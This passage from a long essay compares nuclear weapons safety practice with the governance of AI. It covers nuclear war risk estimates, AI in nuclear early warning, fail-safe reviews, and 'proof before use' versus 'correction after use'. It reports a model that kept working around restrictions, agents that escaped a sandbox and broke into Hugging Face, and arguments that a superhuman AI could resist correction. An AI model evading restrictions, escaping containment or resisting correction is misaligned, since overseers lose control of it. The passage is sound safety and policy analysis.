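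- A risk of 0.1% a year is too low, because it implies that current policies could last about 1,000 years. At the past rate of one major crisis in 66 years, that period would contain about 15 crises, and Hellman thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war.

Hellman therefore estimated the risk of nuclear war at about 1% a year, with a range from a third of a percent to 3%. For a child born today who lives 85 years, that range implies a 25% to 92% chance of war in their lifetime.

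The upper limit is cautious, since the rule of three gives about 4.5%. The lower limit is much weaker, because it depends on how dangerous a crisis is. President Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 between one in three and even, but his adviser McGeorge Bundy put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. Fifteen such crises would almost certainly produce a war at Kennedy's odds, but would have only a 14% chance of doing so at Bundy's. Bundy's estimate implies a yearly risk of about 0.015%, well below Hellman's lower limit.

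The frequency of crises is just as uncertain. One crisis in 66 years is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one in 12 years to one in 2,600 years. Combining the extremes gives a yearly risk of nuclear war between about one in 25 and one in 260,000. The true risk is unlikely to be at either end of this range, which spans four orders of magnitude.

Later discoveries favor the higher estimates of the risk. Bundy and Kennedy did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that one captain, under attack from American practice depth charges, had reportedly ordered his torpedo armed before another officer talked him out of using it. Hellman thinks a 25% chance that the captain would have fired it is reasonable, since one of the two officers wanted to, but this is a guess based on one dispute aboard one submarine. The method is more convincing as a way to find dangers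 such as Concorde's tires, which needed attention whether or not anyone could calculate the chance of a crash.

### Where AI is entering

Computers have handled parts of nuclear warning and command since the 1960s, mostly by following rules that programmers wrote. Machine learning instead finds patterns in examples. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which reports on a February meeting of more than 60 specialists, lists eight parts of the nuclear system where machine learning could be used: weapons research, monitoring and early warning, advice to leaders, war planning, communications, maintenance, managing forces, and directing forces in a war.

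Lin (2025) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that no country's specific uses of AI in nuclear command were public. Planning is a partial exception. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, writes in an essay for the Federation's report that American analysts already use machine learning to sort the satellite images that inform much military targeting, including nuclear targeting.

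By September 2026, the United States, China and Russia were all racing to bring AI into nuclear command, according to Kimball's editorial for the Arms Control Association, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from the same month, lists intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support as areas where AI is already used. Its examples come from conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran, so they are better evidence of where AI is heading than of how much nuclear operations already use it.

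Some governments have promised to keep people in charge of launch decisions. The United States said in 2022 that it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made similar commitments, and in November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control the decision. Horowitz's list of states that have made such statements includes these four but not Russia or the other four nuclear-armed states.

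Kimball calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because the states have not agreed on what it means or how to enforce it. Long's essay shows why the definition matters. American presidents have a binder of reference material on their nuclear options. An aide could put the same pages on a tablet, add links to databases, let software guess what else the president wants to know, and finally let it recommend a course of action. Each step seems modest, and a human would still make the final decision.

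### Learning from examples that do not exist

Machine learning needs examples with known answers. Waymo's engineers get them from millions of miles of driving, and OpenAI gets them from conversations. Missile warning provides thousands of harmless detections a year and some test launches, but no examples of a nuclear attack. As Horowitz notes, developers would have to train a warning system on simulated attacks, which makes a hidden flaw more likely. Simulations also include only what their designers expect an enemy to do.

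Real alarms are a poor test of such a system because the right answer has always been "no attack." A program that gave that answer every time would have been correct about all 3,850 detections in the senators' count, but it would be useless. Engineers could show within a year that an AI system had halved the number of possible threats officers must evaluate, but they could not show from experience that it would still recognize a real attack. If it had lost that ability, nobody would find out, just as nobody could tell from outside that the Polaris warheads were corroding.

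Lin gives an example of the opposite error. He argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have judged the alarm of November 1979 to be real, because a realistic test feeds in exactly the data an attack would produce. A system that read NORAD's processed results would have made this error, but one that read the satellites and radars directly would have found nothing unusual, as the officers did when they checked. Lin's broader point is still sound, because software can use only the information its designers connect to it, while an officer can phone a radar station.

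Supporters of AI in missile warning expect it to reduce errors. Long thinks it could quickly compare a new signal with records of past launches and with intelligence on an adversary's readiness. He considers the risk of an AI false alarm modest compared with that of the present, partly automated system. Horowitz adds that faster detection could give leaders more time to think. The extra time matters most for submarine-launched missiles, which can arrive in much less than the 30 minutes or so a land-based missile takes.

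The case for AI in maintenance is stronger, because parts wear out often enough for engineers to check its predictions. Long suggests that AI might also help prevent errors like the Minot flight of 2007, though the control center there did not consult the database it already had.

Critics worry most about failures that would appear only in a crisis. An enemy might jam sensors or feed them false signals, and forces on both sides would be moving in ways the training data did not include. People also tend to trust a machine that is usually right, which psychologists call automation bias. An officer who had watched a program classify thousands of detections correctly would find it harder to judge an alarm false, as Petrov did.

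Officers might also lose practice. If software resolved 95% of possible threats by itself, the crews who evaluated about 98 a year in 1979 and 1980 would have handled about five, and those would have been the most confusing ones. Faster decisions could also be harmful, because slower ones leave room for diplomacy, as one of the Federation's panelists pointed out. The minutes AI saves help only if leaders use them to think and commanders do not plan to act sooner.

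Horowitz finds both sides plausible and says there is too little evidence to settle the matter. He expects most militaries to be careful, because they want weapons that work and dislike giving up control. He thinks a state's decision to automate will depend mainly on how confident it is that it could retaliate after a surprise attack. That is reassuring about the United States, which has submarines to retaliate with, but less so about countries with small arsenals, which would have the strongest reason to automate and the least time to check a warning.

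### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is an independent, periodic examination of how a country's nuclear and related systems could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use of its weapons. In an article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Isabelle Williams calls for every nuclear-armed state to carry out new reviews that cover AI. She argues that earlier reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as designed, that human judgment was central and that engineers could test the technology adequately, but that these assumptions may no longer hold. Reviewers would first have to find out where AI is already in use, including in the intelligence and planning systems that inform nuclear decisions.

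The Federation's report suggests that evaluators measure false alarms, try to deceive the system, watch for changes in its performance over time, and assess the people and the software together. It also recommends barriers against gradual expansion of a system's use, so that nobody could start using a maintenance tool to advise on launch decisions without a new review. Kimball wants regular reports from military officials on their use of AI, independent audits, and automatic "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from escalating toward nuclear use.

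Reviews of this kind could find dangerous designs before they cause a false alarm. A careful reviewer in 1978 might have asked why NORAD's test message looked like an attack report, or whether simulated attacks could reach the live screens. But a review cannot measure how often a system would fail in a nuclear crisis, because there are too few cases. It can also go out of date, since companies update AI models much faster than governments review nuclear systems.

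Each country would probably have to conduct its own review. Lin doubts that states could verify limits on one another's use of AI, even with highly intrusive inspections, but he thinks each can reduce its own risk by choosing where to use it. He considers a use safer when the stakes are low, people have time to review the output, the criteria for success are clear, and operators can isolate the software if it fails. Predicting when a missile part will wear out meets those conditions, but deciding whether an attack has begun does not, because a wrong answer could start a nuclear war and officers may have only minutes to check it.

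## Proof before use and correction after use: two ways to manage safety

Engineers can correct a program that predicts wear in missile parts as it makes mistakes, but a program that judges whether an attack has begun would have to be reliable before anyone depended on it.

Proof before use is roughly how the United States came to manage the risk of accidental nuclear explosions. Engineers design the system to make the failure nearly impossible, commanders limit when it could happen, officials certify the result, and everyone accepts the cost and delay. "Proof" here means an argument good enough for someone to certify, not a demonstration by testing alone.

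OpenAI manages ChatGPT through correction after use. The company releases a new version, often in stages, watches for failures and repairs them, and accepts that some users will be harmed first. Nobody relies on one approach alone. OpenAI tests its models before release, and Sandia's engineers learned a great deal from parts they had burned. But when the evidence is incomplete, proof before use requires people to keep the system out of service, while correction after use lets them put it into service and learn from the results.

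### Wildavsky's case for learning from error

The best-known theory of this choice comes from Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988), which calls the two strategies anticipation and resilience and argues that resilience is usually better. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, quotes his definitions. Anticipation is "a mode of control by a central mind" that tries to prevent dangers before they do damage. Resilience is "the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest". For example, forbidding a drug until its maker has proved it safe is anticipation, while an industry that can quickly develop drugs for a new disease provides resilience.

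Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, argued that people know little in advance about which dangers will occur. They can imagine far more dangers than will ever happen, and precautions against the ones that never do use up money and attention. Precautions also do hidden harm, because the same technology often causes some harms and prevents others, so blocking it also removes the protection it gives. And people learn how to make something safe largely by using it.

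*Risk and Safety*, an encyclopedia article by Aaron Wildavsky and his son Adam, sets out what each strategy needs. Anticipation works only if people know what will go wrong, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience requires general resources such as wealth, knowledge and good communications, which help with problems nobody foresaw.

The article also makes fun of one in a million, the limit that American regulators often set on the risk from a pollutant. It traces the figure to the Food and Drug Administration's search for a number that was practically zero, and adds that everyone runs about that risk of dying every hour. The arithmetic is right, since the US death rate in 2003 was 840 per 100,000 people a year, or one death per 1.04 million people per hour.

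But risks with the same average death toll can be very different. If 100,000 people each face a one-in-a-million risk of dying in an ordinary hour, the average toll is 0.1 deaths, and the actual toll is almost never more than one. A bomb with a one-in-a-million chance of exploding in an accident and killing all 100,000 has the same average toll, but a city can recover from scattered deaths much more easily than from losing 100,000 people at once.

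According to Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Wildavsky accepted anticipation when people could predict the danger well and knew what to do about it. Otherwise, he preferred to rely more on resilience. In 1968 Sandia's engineers met neither condition, and following Wildavsky's rule strictly would have meant learning from accidental nuclear explosions. Instead, they used strong and weak links to create the predictability that anticipation requires.

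Short, a sociologist, thought Wildavsky went too far in arguing that because society keeps getting safer despite new hazards, the safety benefits of new technology must outweigh its dangers. Short replied that many of those hazards were not new, and that people had discovered them through the kind of public monitoring that Wildavsky distrusted. He also worried that damage to the environment might become irreversible. Wildavsky's argument also relies on the absence of unrecoverable accidents so far, but no society that had suffered one would be around to count as evidence.

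Short also objected that trial and error can leave a society better off on average while some people are harmed by its errors and others get the benefits. A parent whose child crosses the road to a school bus might make the same objection. Trial and error also works only if companies want to learn from their mistakes, and Short noted that they often prefer to avoid the short-term cost.

### How many failures learning takes

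Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 uses at first, and engineers learn enough from each failure to halve the rate. Ten failures would bring the rate down to about one in a million, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The expected number of uses this takes is:

1,000 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 1,023,000

A service with 100 million requests a day handles a million in about 15 minutes, so its rate of improvement depends almost entirely on how quickly its staff notice and repair faults. A million accidents with nuclear weapons would take about 200,000 years at five a year, and ten of them would be nuclear explosions.

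The size of the worst failure therefore matters first, because a society has to absorb every failure that learning requires. Wildavsky thought it could because of what he called the rule of sacrifice, which holds that a system as a whole stays stable because its parts take risks and some of them fail. If one drug company collapses, others learn from its mistake. As Short pointed out, this holds only when the parts fail independently. A chatbot update that reaches every user on the same day puts the whole system at risk.

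Staged deployment is a way to restore the separate parts. A faulty update that harms one user in 1,000 would harm 500,000 people if it reached 500 million users at once, but only 500 in a first stage of 500,000 users. OpenAI found signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of its users in a given week, so it would expect about 350 cases in that first group. If the update's harm looked like psychosis or mania, the company would see about 850 instead. That increase would be obvious to anyone counting cases, but nobody at OpenAI was counting them in April 2025.

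Feedback also has to arrive before the stage ends. The delusions of the ChatGPT user Allan Brooks developed over about three weeks, so a trial lasting a few days would have recorded him as satisfied. The Polaris warheads corroded over years. A short trial gives strong evidence about failures that appear quickly but almost none about slow ones.

Finally, correction requires that someone can undo the mistake. OpenAI could withdraw a flattering update in a day because it kept the model on its own computers. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, cannot withdraw the model, because anyone may have a copy. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) adds that users can cheaply remove a published model's safeguards by training it further on harmful material. A developer can offer access to a model in stages and watch what happens, but publishing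 the weights is a single, irreversible step.

### The case for learning by use

In 2019, OpenAI at first held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company then expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, to arrive in a sudden leap. In that case, developers would learn little about it from weaker systems and could only practice by treating harmless systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, so developers can make each one safer by learning from the last. The company also says gradual release gives society time to adapt.

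Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, took part in the decisions about GPT-2 and disputes this account of it. According to Fortune (2025), he called the model's release "100% consistent" with the company's current philosophy, because OpenAI had released it in increments and shared what it learned each time. If he is right, OpenAI's caution in 2019 was an early form of staged deployment, and the company is now treating an approach that worked as a mistake.

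The strongest evidence for OpenAI's view is how often its expectations have been wrong. After OpenAI began selling access to its models in 2020, it found, as Wildavsky would have predicted, that people often misused them in ways other than the ones it had feared most.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more recent example. The company had given some of its staff a model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. Tests before deployment had not revealed this. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new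 safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior and missed only minor cases. It then restored limited access.

This is a good example of correction after use, with a small first stage and a real pause. But OpenAI published the account on 20 July 2026, the day before it announced that other agents, which it was testing and no customers were using, had broken into Hugging Face. A small first stage limits harm only if the system cannot reach anyone outside it, and an agent that can get out of its sandbox can do that.

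Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. They recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

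Their 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, explains why they would not copy nuclear policy. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs material that is very hard to make. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, since the basic techniques are public and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, a government would have to license models, restrict what people publish, and tighten the rules as the technology improved, and a single cheaper way of training models could then defeat the effort.

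Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend the money on defenses. Their main example is computer security. In the early years of the web, teenagers could bring down major shopping sites. Programmers later built tools, which anyone could download, that search software for flaws far faster than people could unaided. These tools helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition was painful and that schools, hospitals and power grids may go through a similar one. They want governments to pay for testing those systems and to tighten the screening of orders for synthetic biology materials.

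Screening orders prevents harm, so "resilience" in Kapoor and Narayanan's sense includes much of what Wildavsky called anticipation. The anthropologist Mary Douglas, whose work Short reviewed alongside Wildavsky's, had already noticed that institutions built to anticipate disasters can make a population resilient. Kapoor and Narayanan mainly oppose prevention that depends on one barrier in one place. Their computer security example is encouraging, but people survived and could study every failure in it.

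### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that correction after use cannot work for AI that greatly exceeds human ability. Developers train such systems instead of designing them part by part, so they cannot directly determine what a system will try to achieve. They can study and correct a system only while it is too weak to resist. Once it is strong enough to defeat any attempt at correction, its goals must already be acceptable. Developers can practice only on weaker systems, and the first failure of a stronger one leaves no chance to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repair. They propose an international ban on building such systems, which would cut exposure to zero, as the Air Force did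 when it ended the nuclear-armed patrols.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give a system power over important decisions until it had proved reliable in less important ones, so a system with bad goals or poor judgment would usually fail early and do little harm. OpenAI's belief in gradual progress leads to the same reply. If each system is only a little more capable than the last, no single step goes far beyond what is already known.

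*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes the inference that AI is an ordinary technology because its effects are gradual. It argues that the effects may well be gradual at first, but that this does not show they will stay gradual. A supporter of Yudkowsky and Soares could add that a dangerous system might behave well until it had real power, and that a company might treat the system's good record as a reason to give it a larger role.

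Much of this dispute is about how much experience with weaker systems should count toward a stronger one. Insurers face the same question when they decide how much miles driven in Phoenix should count toward estimating risk in Atlanta. Suppose developers have watched a billion uses of today's models without a catastrophe. If each use counts for a millionth of a use of a much stronger model, the record is worth 1,000 trials, and the rule of three puts the stronger model's failure rate below 0.3% per use, which is nowhere near good enough. If the old uses count for nothing, because the stronger model would have options that the weaker ones never had, developers have learned nothing about its failure rate. OpenAI says that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive.

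Like the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's long-running model partly supports both views. The tests missed its persistence, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, but the failure first appeared in a mild form that staff could fix. The gradual view probably describes the next few models better. We can't yet tell whether it will continue to hold, because nobody has built a system past the line.

Proof before use is also difficult for AI, because nobody knows what a proof of safety would look like. A trained model has no equivalent of a nuclear weapon's weak link, a component whose behavior engineers can predict confidently in almost any accident. For now, requiring proof first would therefore mean not building the system.

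### Testing the nuclear comparison

Writers on both sides draw on nuclear history, and several specialists think they do so too heavily. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, observes that people have compared AI to at least fifty other things, but that nuclear weapons have become the dominant comparison. A congressional commission has recommended an AI program modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Gibbons finds the comparison useful in one respect. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few AI companies can each decide to release a model that could eventually harm millions, although the harm from a model would come later, when other people misuse it.

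Klyman and Piliero think the differences matter more than the similarities. A country can run a nuclear power station without making bomb material, but the AI system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace points to a related difference in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists. Inspectors can say roughly how much enriched uranium or plutonium is worth worrying about, but nobody can give such a figure for computing power. Panda also thinks AI may have no "Hiroshima moment" that shows the world it has arrived.

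The most thorough defense of the comparison is Hatz (2025), *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, which reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz agrees that nuclear institutions would rarely transfer directly to AI. But she finds that scholars mostly use the comparison for concepts such as deterrence, examples of what not to do, and historical support for ambitious proposals. Finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful.

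Most of the critics' objections concern the spread of dangerous technology, where the scarcity of bomb material was decisive. They apply much less to comparisons of accidents, because the chance that two safeguards fail together, or that a clean record is luck, does not depend on whether the system contains plutonium. Panda also thinks the lessons about organizations carry over to AI. He writes that the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age came largely from misperception, poor communication and bad incentives, so technical work on an AI system's goals will not be enough.

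In a study that Hatz reviews, Stafford and colleagues modeled rivals racing to develop a technology. They found that spending on safety can raise the total risk, because it encourages the rivals to deploy less mature systems sooner. Something similar may have happened with the sealed-pit bombs, since confidence in their switches made it easier to fly them around the clock.

Klyman and Piliero see more promise in sharing safety technology, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about its coded locks. They quote Jason Matheny, a former American official, who wants an equivalent for AI that a country would be glad to see its competitors use. Hatz summarizes research by Jeffrey Ding suggesting that countries can share simple safety devices fairly easily, but that sharing complex ones requires close cooperation and trust because explaining them may reveal secrets. A safeguard built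 into the training of a leading AI model would probably be hard to share.

### What counts as proof

AI companies already use the language of proof before use. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse them of making it meaningless. Their main example is the safety case, which in engineering is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular purpose and setting. The acceptable level of risk is set first, and the safety case then shows that the system meets it. Khlaaf and Myers West say that Google DeepMind's safety framework reverses this order by using a safety case to set the target. Other proposals promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without saying what would count as one or how unlikely it must be.

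They make a similar complaint about red-teaming. In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack to see whether an organization detects it and responds. In AI, the term usually means trying prompts to see whether a model produces something harmful, which is much narrower.

By contrast, engineers who build emergency shutdown systems for factories use four grades called safety integrity levels. Each has a limit on how often a safeguard may fail when someone needs it. By the rule of three, the limits translate into these numbers of tests:

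| Grade | Failures allowed when needed | Tests without a failure to show the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 30,000 |

The updated GPT-5 failed in 9% of OpenAI's difficult test conversations about suicide. That rate would barely qualify for the lowest grade, though the model probably fails less often in ordinary use.

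The charge is fair about the vocabulary, because nobody can check a promise that specifies neither a number nor a setting. But a number does not guarantee rigor. Carl Walske's 1968 limits were precise, but Sandia's engineers made real progress only when they stopped trying to calculate whether a weapon met them.

Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that democratic institutions largely set America's safety thresholds, and that AI companies are now starting to set them instead. They take their standard from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found risk analysis. He thought technologists should measure risks and let the public decide which ones to accept. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, which is close to the US road death rate in 2013. Nuclear weapons don't fit his principle well, because a Pentagon official settled their limits with a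 few engineers and announced them in a letter. This weakens their historical argument, but not the case for public debate about AI.

A safety case is also hard to write for a general-purpose model, because the model has no single purpose or setting. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting called AI models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others, so a general certificate is almost useless. Engineers could write a proper safety case for a chatbot that schedules warhead maintenance, but probably not for ChatGPT.

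### Reporting laws and pauses in 2026

LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks. Existing laws mostly support correction after use. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was closer to proof before use because it would have required developers of the largest models to have safety measures in place before training them. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI, 2024), a free-market think tank, cited Wildavsky against the bill. It thought the bill assumed that a government committee could choose the right measures.

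The law California passed the following year, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies mainly on disclosure. Since January 2026, it has required developers to publish their safety plans and report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report. The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay since August 2025.

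These laws focus on harm that has already happened. The European definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious damage to health or property, breaches of fundamental rights, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. California's covers loss of control over a model when it results in injury or death. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and began during a test, so a company could argue that these laws did not require it to report the attack.

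That leaves out the most useful evidence about rare disasters. Neither bomb at Goldsboro injured anyone, and engineers learned more from them than from years of uneventful flights. Hatz cites a proposal by Ortega that AI developers should decide in advance which events count as incidents, including near misses. Regulators would also need to know how much use or testing the reports cover. None of the three laws requires companies to publish those figures, so a rising number of incidents could mean that models were getting worse or only that people were using them more.

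Some companies have also begun to limit exposure, which is part of proof before use. OpenAI paused its long-running model and, after the break-in, part of its training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model's goals match what people want). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

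The wait gives staff time to catch problems before a new model helps to build its successor, but it can reliably reveal only frequent ones. Two weeks without an incident would show, with 95% confidence, only that incidents happen less often than about once every five days on average. The wait also cannot reveal failures that occur only during capabilities research, because nobody will be using the model for that yet.

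A longer wait would reveal more but cost more, and competitors might not wait. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, describes the largest AI companies as hostages of one another, since each may feel compelled to follow a reckless rival, and suggests that they regulate themselves, as the nuclear industry managed to do. Anthropic can probably wait 14 days on its own. Waiting a year would bring the limit down to about three incidents a year, but few companies would accept that unless their rivals agreed to do the same or a government required it of them all.
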